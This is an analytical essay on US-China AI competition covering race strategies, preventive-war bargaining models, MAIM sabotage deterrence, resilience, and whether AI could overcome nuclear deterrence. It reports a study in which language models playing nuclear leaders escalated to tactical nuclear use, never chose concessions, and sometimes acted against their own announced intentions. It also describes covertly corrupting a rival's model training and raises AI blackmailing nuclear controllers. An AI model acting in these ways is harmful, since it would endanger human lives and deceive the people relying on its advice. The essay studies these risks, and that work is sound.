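In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. By April 2025 the Trump administration was considering a similar initiative, according to CNAS. Trump had also announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure, on the second day of his term. CNAS sees Stargate as a sign of the same ambition, but it is a commercial building programme, unlike the original Manhattan Project, which was secret and military.

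The administration's AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", followed in July 2025. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) quotes its promise that victory would bring "a new golden age of human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The plan promotes exports of American AI technology, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the aim was for American models on American hardware to do as much of the world's AI work as possible. This is a contest for customers, unlike the race to AGI that the commission recommended.

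Werbach contrasts the plan with the Biden administration's policy, which treated AI as a race that the United States could lead but might never win. Biden tried to slow China's progress at the frontier while promoting safe AI at home. It makes sense to keep working on shared problems during a race that has no end, but if winning is everything, privacy, bias and misinformation matter only when they affect the result. The Trump administration accordingly cut back work on AI governance but kept some on cybersecurity and alignment, where failures could threaten national security.

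Trump applied the same reasoning to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. Chen reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said he wanted to keep the American lead. The next day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*, he wrote that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He has also called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax".

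His reply left more room for restraint than its language suggests. Trump rejected new restrictions but said that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that his administration had used it to stop activity it considered potentially harmful. American and Chinese officials were also planning to discuss frontier AI safety that month, according to Chen's sources. But Trump assumed that slowing down would help China, which Amodei's chip restrictions are meant to prevent.

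### Whether the United States could lead first and negotiate later

Using a lead to make time for safety work requires a bigger lead than the United States seems to have. In May 2026 Anthropic put American systems at least several months ahead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei's November essay put the leading American companies rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead and the upper end of Anthropic's 12 to 24 months are therefore hopes. To reach them, the United States would have to restrict China's access to computing power more tightly and protect its own research much better. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that American laboratories were so insecure that China could steal their most important methods.

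A company can't use the whole national lead to slow down, either. In November 2026 Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China, but almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

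The United States could therefore be far ahead of China and still be unable to slow down, because its companies would be racing each other. A law could solve that problem. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Safety work could continue during the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Unless China's progress slowed as well, even a 90-day wait could use up half of a six-month lead.

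The government might refuse to delay AI development even with a two-year lead. The case for getting ahead is that coming second would be disastrous, and a president who believes this has a reason to object to every delay. He also won't know exactly how close China is. Trump is already hostile to a slowdown. Defenders can reply that if the lead were two years, a six-month delay would still leave the US ahead on any plausible estimate of China's progress. They can also point out that companies already delay models voluntarily. Mark Zuckerberg, who opposes an industry-wide slowdown, cites Meta's decision to hold back its Muse agent over safety concerns. These delays show that developers will give up some speed, but they are much shorter than the six months Aschenbrenner thinks might be necessary, and none happened during an intelligence explosion.

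Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China would stand by while the American lead grew, and Aschenbrenner himself expects the temptation to strike first, for instance at a rival's data centres, to be "tremendous". His late bargain is meant to give China a better option. But an American promise not to interfere would be least credible when he wants the United States to make it, because nobody could force a country with a decisive advantage to keep its word. Chinese leaders could foresee this years in advance, while they still had other options.

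Aschenbrenner's offer is at least easier for Beijing to accept than Amodei's entente, since a coalition formed to promote democracy would threaten the Communist Party's rule even if it kept the peace. But his nuclear precedent doesn't help much with China. In 1946, when the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. The nonproliferation regime came later and let the Soviet Union keep its weapons. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence is different because China would have no time to catch up. If so, the eventual bargain would be more likely, but China would also have a stronger reason to act before the bargaining starts.

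Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against American security interests, regardless of its ethics. Bauschard shares Katzke and Futerman's doubt that the United States could control an AI powerful enough to be decisive. Aschenbrenner argues that the lead is meant to provide time to solve this problem. That time helps only if the problem can be solved in a year or two, and nobody knows whether it can.

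### Liberty at home

The values argument depends on the winner remaining a democracy, and Katzke and Futerman think a monopoly on superintelligence would probably prevent that. An American president with AI-run police and surveillance would depend as little on cooperative officials as a dictator would. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone would find it hard to resist using such power against opponents, but he hopes the constitutional system America's founders designed would be strong enough.

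Events have given critics reason to doubt the entente. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, objects that it divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while ignoring what the American government is doing. Werbach finds that the American government's use of AI has become more like China's. Trump's Department of Government Efficiency pushed to combine federal data, and immigration officers are expanding their use of facial recognition. Werbach suggests that the two governments might cooperate in resisting limits on such practices. CNAS adds that American technology companies often accommodate authoritarian governments abroad, and that the United States lacks a clear idea of how AI should strengthen democracy.

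Defenders can say that the comparison with China still favours the United States, where voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it. That is true for now and is a good reason to care who leads, but it is a weaker reason to want one country, or one president, to have a monopoly. In The Decoder's summary of his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's safeguard is that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Someone would have to enforce that rule against the government with the most powerful AI. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals for regulation. He says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

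### Competing while leaving room for agreements

People who see AI as a long competition without a finish line can cooperate with China on some things now. Anthropic describes AI this way and supports safety talks with Chinese experts, though it expects those talks to go better if the United States is well ahead. Diario TI reports that Amodei would combine safety coordination with continued export controls. CNAS wants decisive technical superiority but also recommends more diplomacy on military AI and on AI in nuclear command, along with discreet efforts on AI safety.

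Aschenbrenner's view leaves much less room for early cooperation. If a few months could decide the outcome, any agreement that slowed the United States down would be dangerous until the contest was nearly over. He could still accept a hotline, or an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, because neither would affect who reached superintelligence first.

Werbach thinks the best opportunities for cooperation are in frontier safety, where both governments want advanced systems to behave as their creators intend. Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that only a human could launch a nuclear strike, and scientists from both countries already meet to discuss extreme risks. He also sees room for joint work on testing methods and on tracing powerful models that terrorists or criminals have used. He doesn't expect either country to give up AI that can find unknown software flaws or recruit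 spies, because its own armed forces and intelligence services can use those abilities.

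## Whether the race could cause a war, and the case for deterring and preparing

Aschenbrenner and his critics agree that a government losing the race to superintelligence might attack the one that is winning. But war is so destructive that both governments would nearly always do better by striking a deal, so anyone who predicts a war has to explain why the deal would fail. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war* set out the standard explanations, and two of them fit AI closely.

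### A feared shift in power

Suppose the United States and China are in dispute over something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth an average of 40 to each side (half of 100, minus 10). Any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 is therefore better for both than war.

Now suppose Chinese leaders expect American AI to cut their chance of winning to 20 percent by next year. A war next year would be worth 70 to the United States (80 minus 10), so it would accept no less than 70 in a deal, and China could get at most 30. Fighting today is still worth 40 to China, so China attacks. Both countries would have preferred a permanent split of, say, 55 for the United States and 45 for China to war. But the United States would have no reason to honour that split once its AI was ready, and Chinese leaders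 know it. Here the commitment problem again leads to war, this time a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later.

China attacks in this example because the expected shift in power, worth 30, is bigger than the two countries' combined costs of fighting, which are 20. If nuclear weapons raised the cost of war to 60 for each side, fighting today would be worth minus 10 to China, and it would do better to give up the whole prize. The second case is closer to the real situation of two nuclear powers, unless Chinese leaders believe that by losing the race they would lose something worth far more than the prize, such as the survival of their state.

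*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines three scenarios for such a war and judges its probability low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The AI newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables Burdette and Demelash used: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well a preventive attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first country to get AGI will keep its advantage.

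Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This may be because a state that already has AGI can see what it does, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. The state with AGI may also have better weapons, which would make an attack easier. If they are right, an American victory in the race wouldn't end the danger of war. If the United States built a superintelligence while a Chinese project was a few months behind, the president would have to decide whether to let China catch up.

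Rendall and colleagues have further doubts about preventive war. Nobody has seen a superintelligent system, so officials may dismiss the idea as science fiction. An attack on a rival's AI programme might not work. And it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power to stop something that looks harmless. But governments have accepted terrible risks before. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* cites John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis escalating to nuclear war was "1 in 3 to even". Rendall and colleagues think a government might run a similar risk if it could see that a rival's best systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

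Officials' disbelief is therefore some protection against war, but it may not last. Import AI describes a trap for people who advise governments on AI. Convincing leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may make an attack more likely, but if advisers keep quiet, those leaders won't prepare for the other dangers, including loss of control.

### Misjudged strength and shorter decisions

Fearon's other explanation is that two governments may disagree about who would win. Suppose American leaders think they have a 70 percent chance of winning and Chinese leaders think they have a 60 percent chance. If each side would still lose 10 by fighting, the United States will insist on at least 60 and China on at least 50, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. In principle they could compare their evidence and settle on one estimate, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Each also has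 secrets that lose their value once the other side learns them, such as a way into the enemy's computer networks.

AI could make such disagreements more common because it is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. In a crisis, leaders would also have to make sense of huge amounts of AI-generated information, some of it planted by the enemy or by a third country that wanted to provoke a fight.

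Brundage, in the Perry World House collection, describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. One country's automated systems react to a perceived threat, the other country's systems react to that, and the fighting becomes serious before any leader understands what is happening. The same could happen without anyone formally handing the decision to AI, if officers rely too heavily on an AI system's recommendations.

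The gravest case would be automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Rendall and colleagues think this might appeal to weaker nuclear states that are losing ground. They acknowledge that AI could make such decisions more rational, since it may be less prone to human emotions and biases. But it might miss things that people grasp intuitively, and adversaries have found many ways to manipulate today's models.

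Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also wrote for the Perry World House collection, thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars start because somebody decides to fight, not by accident. That is reassuring about most of the ways AI might confuse a crisis, but it is weaker evidence against a flash war, because people had time to decide before past wars began.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

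*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers some evidence about how AI systems might behave in a crisis. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a contest over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and a fear that the enemy was about to strike first.

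On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both players moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't know that this was an accident.

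At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. The models also went much further:

| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so the bottom row represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times a simulated accident had pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them chose was to return to the starting position.

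Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a time limit. A government that expects its rival to achieve superintelligence within months faces something like a deadline. But Payne cautions that the time limits were built into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

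The games can't show how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. The countries were imaginary, no one would die, and every game produced a winner. There were no human players, so we can't know from the experiment whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which compared language models with national security experts in a US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. The practical worry is that defence ministries are already exploring AI for analysis and decision support, and an adviser that never suggests a concession could be dangerous even if a person makes the final decision.

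### Taiwan's chip factories

A war over AI might start in Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. American companies such as Nvidia depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. China claims the island, and the dispute was dangerous long before concerns about superintelligence arose. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to add to the tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

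Taiwan's chip factories offer China a way to slow American AI without attacking American territory. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips, and Washington might not know whether AI had prompted it, because Beijing could present it as part of the long dispute over Taiwan's sovereignty. China would suffer too if it relied on the same factories. But Brundage points out in the Perry World House collection that China may come to make more of its own chips, which would leave it with less to lose if Taiwan's factories stopped working.

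A war over Taiwan could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI, and Mueller notes that either country might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. This could happen even if neither government believed AI would give a decisive advantage, as long as both thought it mattered to their economies and armed forces.

### Whether faster progress would be safer

Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, would rather get to AGI quickly because rivals may misjudge each other in the meantime. She compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and limits and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which would leave a long time for similar mistakes.

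Kreps also thinks AGI could help prevent wars once it arrived, mainly as a forecasting tool. Before imposing a blockade, for example, a government could use it to estimate how the other side would interpret the move and what might follow. If rival governments built their own systems but agreed on how to test them and what assumptions to use, their forecasts might converge, and they would be less likely to misread each other. They could do this without revealing how their systems worked.

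Payne's results are discouraging for this idea, at least with current models. The models' forecasts were fairly accurate in open-ended games but sometimes failed badly under a deadline. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2's final, devastating escalation. In one of them, Gemini had also written that the restraint might be hiding preparations for a strike. Better systems might do better, but leaders who have seen a forecasting tool work in calm periods could trust it in a crisis, when it fails.

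Brundage sees the speed of change as the danger. The Cold War became more stable only after years of diplomacy, military contacts and thinking about deterrence, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike, even on incomplete information.

Kreps and Brundage worry about different causes of war, and Fearon's model allows for both. Openness helps when two governments misjudge each other's strength, because better information brings their estimates closer together, but not when a government correctly sees that it is about to fall far behind. In the first example, Chinese leaders attacked because they knew exactly what American AI would do to their chances. Faster progress would make such shifts in power larger and leave less time to negotiate over them. Kreps therefore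 makes a stronger case for openness than for speed, though she admits that openness is hard to achieve. A government that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may put itself at a disadvantage.

### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, asks what would stop a frightened government from attacking. He thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter most, whether or not they are right. Fearon argues in the same collection that AI won't overturn nuclear deterrence, but a government that thought otherwise could still start a war. Japan's leaders went to war with the United States in 1941, disastrously, because they were desperate about what would happen if they waited.

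China's leaders may not want to attack. Mueller suggests they could let American companies make the breakthroughs, then copy or steal the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack in case they do consider one.

The most direct way to deter an attack is to make it likely to fail. The United States could harden its data centres, hide some of them, spread them among its allies and keep spare capacity so that it could recover quickly. But it would have to spend most of the money in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the defender has left exposed, such as a power line, a chip factory or a researcher. Mueller includes attacks on the enemy's offensive capabilities in this approach, but they could start the war they were supposed to prevent.

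Threatening to retaliate may be cheaper, since the United States already pays for armed forces that can fight China. It should work well against a bombing campaign, which nobody could carry out anonymously. It works less well against a small cyberattack or sabotage that the attacker can deny. A threat to retaliate in kind may also fail to deter a country that is behind. Like a chess player trading a rook for a queen, in Mueller's comparison, that country might gladly accept a smaller loss to inflict a larger one.

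The remaining option is to make peace more attractive. The two governments could exchange some technology or let each other see enough of their work to reduce suspicion. Even a multinational project that excluded China might reassure Beijing if Chinese leaders expected America's allies to restrain Washington. Such rewards work best when they are ongoing and stop if the other side misbehaves, because then neither side has to trust a single promise about the distant future.

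These methods can conflict. A government can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival, and sharing technology may help the rival attack. Mueller therefore favours measures with few of these drawbacks, such as getting better at tracing covert attacks. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. American officials have trouble following this advice because AI companies have every reason to make large claims to investors, and because the president declares that whoever wins AI wins.

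### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI, proposed a strategy centred on deterrence by sabotage. They call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, when each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a government that saw a rival trying to dominate through AI would disable the rival's project. It could start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting the training of its models. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Because each side would expect this, neither would try to dominate. The three believe that sabotage is easy enough that the superpowers are already in this situation.

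IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from a think tank that studies AI policy, breaks the argument into three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China will therefore sabotage the American project.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

If all three claims are true, the United States won't develop superintelligence on its own. But each claim depends on the one before it. For example, if the first has a 70 percent chance of being true, and each later one has a 70 percent chance if the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about one in three.

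Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and one of them later summarised their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They see no obvious point at which to attack, because AI improves step by step and it is hard to say which step turns ordinary research into a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most concerned about projects in which AI would improve itself with little human involvement, and they want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond. This narrows the problem but doesn't remove it, since AI already does part of the work of building its successors. Some vagueness may help, because, as Mueller observes in his own chapter, a precise red line lets an opponent go right up to it safely. But a vague red line makes it easier for two governments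 to misread each other.

Another objection is that neither government is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Defenders of MAIM can reply that big data centres are hard to hide and that spies can supply some of the missing information. Brundage agrees that outsiders can make informed estimates of a country's computing power, but points out that it is much harder to tell what the computers are doing or how good the algorithms are. The strategy also conflicts with the demand for better security at American laboratories, because if China could no longer see inside them, it would have to guess when to attack.

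The attacks also seem unlikely to work. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Supporters reply that corrupting a few crucial training runs might be enough. But the target would repair the damage and improve its defences, so the saboteur would have to keep succeeding, and each attempt would risk discovery and retaliation.

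Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. This would make the threat of attack more believable, but it could also make attacks more common. In Fearon's model, a preventive attack makes sense when the feared shift in power is larger than the expected losses from fighting, and sabotage that kills few people reduces those losses. MAIM works only if a government that fears sabotage gives up its project. If the government carries on and prepares to hit back, the two countries may end up in the conflict that the strategy was meant to prevent.

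### Riding out the danger

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, which aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Its name recalls one of them, the introduction of weapons that could ride out a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines. Once both superpowers had such weapons, neither had much to gain by shooting first, and neither had to launch at the first alarm.

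Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States make its whole AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve little. They also recommend developing ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries build, even if those weapons change quickly, and they want to leave future leaders with as many options as possible in a world with advanced AI.

Fearon's model shows why this could help. A government that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to strike before it happens. In the first example, China attacked because it expected its chance of winning to fall from 50 percent to 20 percent. If it had been confident of countering most American advances, it might have expected a fall to only 40 percent. The shift would then have been worth 10, less than the combined cost of 20, and the two countries could have reached a deal that both would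 keep.

American preparations make the United States less afraid of a Chinese breakthrough but do nothing to make China less afraid of an American one. They could make China more afraid if its officials thought the new defences would let the United States attack without fear of retaliation. Mueller argues in his earlier chapter that most measures for protecting an AI industry add little offensive power, though this is more convincing for backup data centres than for new weapons. The strategy would do more to prevent war if China prepared in the same way, and either country could start without the other's agreement.

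Rideout offers much less against a truly decisive advantage, because a country can't ride out a weapon that nobody can counter. Its supporters can reply that no strategy does well in that case, and that leaders won't know beforehand whether they are in it. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* makes the related point that policymakers could often see the trends behind past upheavals, but failed to plan for the hardest versions and had to improvise.

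Brian Jackson, another RAND researcher, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that resilience would help the United States compete as well as keep it safe. He borrows an idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected, because one failure sets off others before anyone understands what has gone wrong. Companies are now adding AI agents to systems of this kind. In a 2026 Deloitte survey, almost a quarter of companies that used AI said they were using agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

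If AI accidents are going to be common, a country's advantage will depend on its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents. For example, one country might adopt advanced AI immediately and gain 10 units a year, but lose 4 a year to accidents and misuse. Another might start two years later, gain the same amount each year and lose only 1. The first would lead initially, but by the end of the sixth year both would have a net gain of 36, and the second would lead from then on. Jackson thinks even a modest advantage in managing risk could let a country that was slower to reach advanced AI win the longer competition that follows.

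Jackson assumes that the benefits arrive gradually and that the leader can't use its early advantage to stop others from catching up. His argument would fail in the kind of race Aschenbrenner expects. But if Jackson's assumptions are right, a country that comes second can recover, and leaders who believed this would have much less reason to attack. His proposals are also easier to start on than a treaty, since companies, cities and states can carry out many of them without waiting for the US or Chinese government.

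### What would show how great the danger is

There has never been a war over AI, so estimates of the danger rest on comparisons with other weapons. The closest comparison is with attacks on nuclear programmes, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States do, so attacking either country's AI industry would be far more dangerous for the attacker, which supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate for open war. That risk has less bearing on covert sabotage, which a government might try because it expected to avoid a war.

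Engineers could estimate answers to some of the remaining questions, such as how long a given attack would delay a large AI project and how quickly its owners could recover. Mueller calls for serious exercises in which specialists play the attacker and look for weak points. Preventive attack and MAIM would both look much less plausible if the likely delay were a few weeks, but a delay of two years would make attack a real option for a frightened government.

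It is harder to find out what leaders would do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants face an AI-related national security crisis and advise a simulated National Security Advisor. Such exercises can show whether people treat a rival's progress as an emergency, and whether they consider how the other side will see their response. But they are designed to help the United States prepare, and the danger depends just as much on China. The most useful evidence would show whether senior Chinese officials expect an American lead in AI to threaten their state's survival, and whether they think they could stop it.

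## Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

An American lead in AI would threaten the survival of the Chinese state only if it could overcome China's nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this. Katzke and Futerman assume it for the sake of argument, so the best-known case for racing and one of the best-known cases against it share a premise. James Fearon thinks the premise is probably false, and his chapter in the Perry World House collection, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, is the fullest case for doubting it.

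### What nuclear weapons changed

Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that nuclear weapons mattered so much because a country could use them to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The size of a country's population and economy therefore matters much less than it used to. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it and has failed to end its nuclear programme through talks or threats. Even if AGI made the American economy many times larger than China's, China could still destroy American cities.

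Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. A country with better AI might get its way on issues its rival cares little about, but it couldn't force the rival to give up its independence.

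To escape this situation, a country would need either to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible.

### Why a disarming strike would be so hard

Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons and its enemy has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. A 99.9 percent chance per weapon raises this to about 90 percent, which still leaves about one chance in ten that at least one weapon survives.

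Fearon also doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate an attacker's chance of success. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles, then hit them all at about the same time, and thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as planned. An AI system that manages air traffic can learn from daily experience, but nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire nuclear force.

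The defender can make the problem harder. Edward Geist, whose 2023 book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, argues that combining the readings from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any computer, especially if the defender uses decoys. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States could put some in Lake Superior and China some in Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. Governments could also hide weapons on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

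A cyberattack might not avoid these difficulties, because a government can keep its launch systems off outside networks and check orders against random codes printed on paper. Even if an attack disabled the enemy's communications, the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored.

### Why a perfect defence would be harder still

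Fearon thinks a leak-proof missile defence is even less likely than a disarming strike. An attacker can add missiles and decoys until the defence can't keep up, or use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. It can program them before launch, so the defender has no later communications to hijack.

A government facing a rival with a near-perfect missile shield could still smuggle small nuclear bombs into that country, perhaps along the routes that drug traffickers use. Ukraine showed that smuggling weapons can work when it hid drones deep inside Russia and used them to attack airfields in 2025.

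Fearon objects to imagining an AI so powerful that it would catch the smugglers too. If we assume AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, he argues, no policy could protect against it. Racing to build it would make little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He suggests asking what AI couldn't do. For example, it couldn't predict a general's route if the general chose it by tossing a coin in private.

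He makes one large exception, for AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. He isn't sure what anyone could do about that. Rendall and colleagues relay a broader objection, that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

That is a fair reason not to be certain that Fearon is right, but it doesn't show that a disarming strike would work. To order one, a president would have to risk American cities on an untested plan that perhaps no human understood.

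Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more promising without making it safe. The threatened country would then build more weapons or spread them out, and the resulting arms race would create its own dangers.

### Weapons for everyone

Fearon is more worried about AI that many people can use than about AI that one government monopolises. If AGI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Governments have reasons to hold back, including the threat of retaliation and the risk of infecting their own populations, but a terrorist or a small cult may not care about either. Fearon also expects AI to make propaganda more effective, which could leave people too distrustful of one another and of their governments to deal with such threats.

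There is already evidence that some dangerous abilities spread quickly. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model studied Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received and turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Building a biological weapon is much harder, because someone has to make and deliver the pathogen. But a government that wants to keep such abilities away from criminals has to worry about every capable model that is free to download, whichever country leads.

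The United States and China have a common interest here, much as Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Fearon expects the shared interest to be harder to act on this time, because the research that could produce a pathogen also produces medicines and is difficult to monitor.

### A century of progress in a decade

The best argument against Fearon is that AI could change the world too fast for a rival to take countermeasures. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that once AI can do research as well as people, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They start from a standard economic model:

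growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is the amount of research being done, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent on S is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts, so doubling their number raises the rate of progress by only about 68 percent. The equation divides by A^2.4 because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

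Over the past century, research effort has grown by roughly 4 percent a year, which in this model produces technological growth of 1.25 percent a year. Making technology advance ten times as fast for a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, a thousand times that requirement.

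The margin is smaller than it looks. In a footnote, they consider a model in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work because each experiment has to finish before the next can start. Progress in that model would still be a little over ten times faster, but this figure leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They concede that the case is no longer clear once that difficulty is included.

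*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier step, whether AI could greatly speed up AI research itself. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The answer depends on a quantity called *r*, which compares how fast the automated workforce grows with how fast the research gets harder. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

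Estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. But Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If researchers need ever larger experiments to find improvements, a shortage of computing power could also prevent the explosion altogether.

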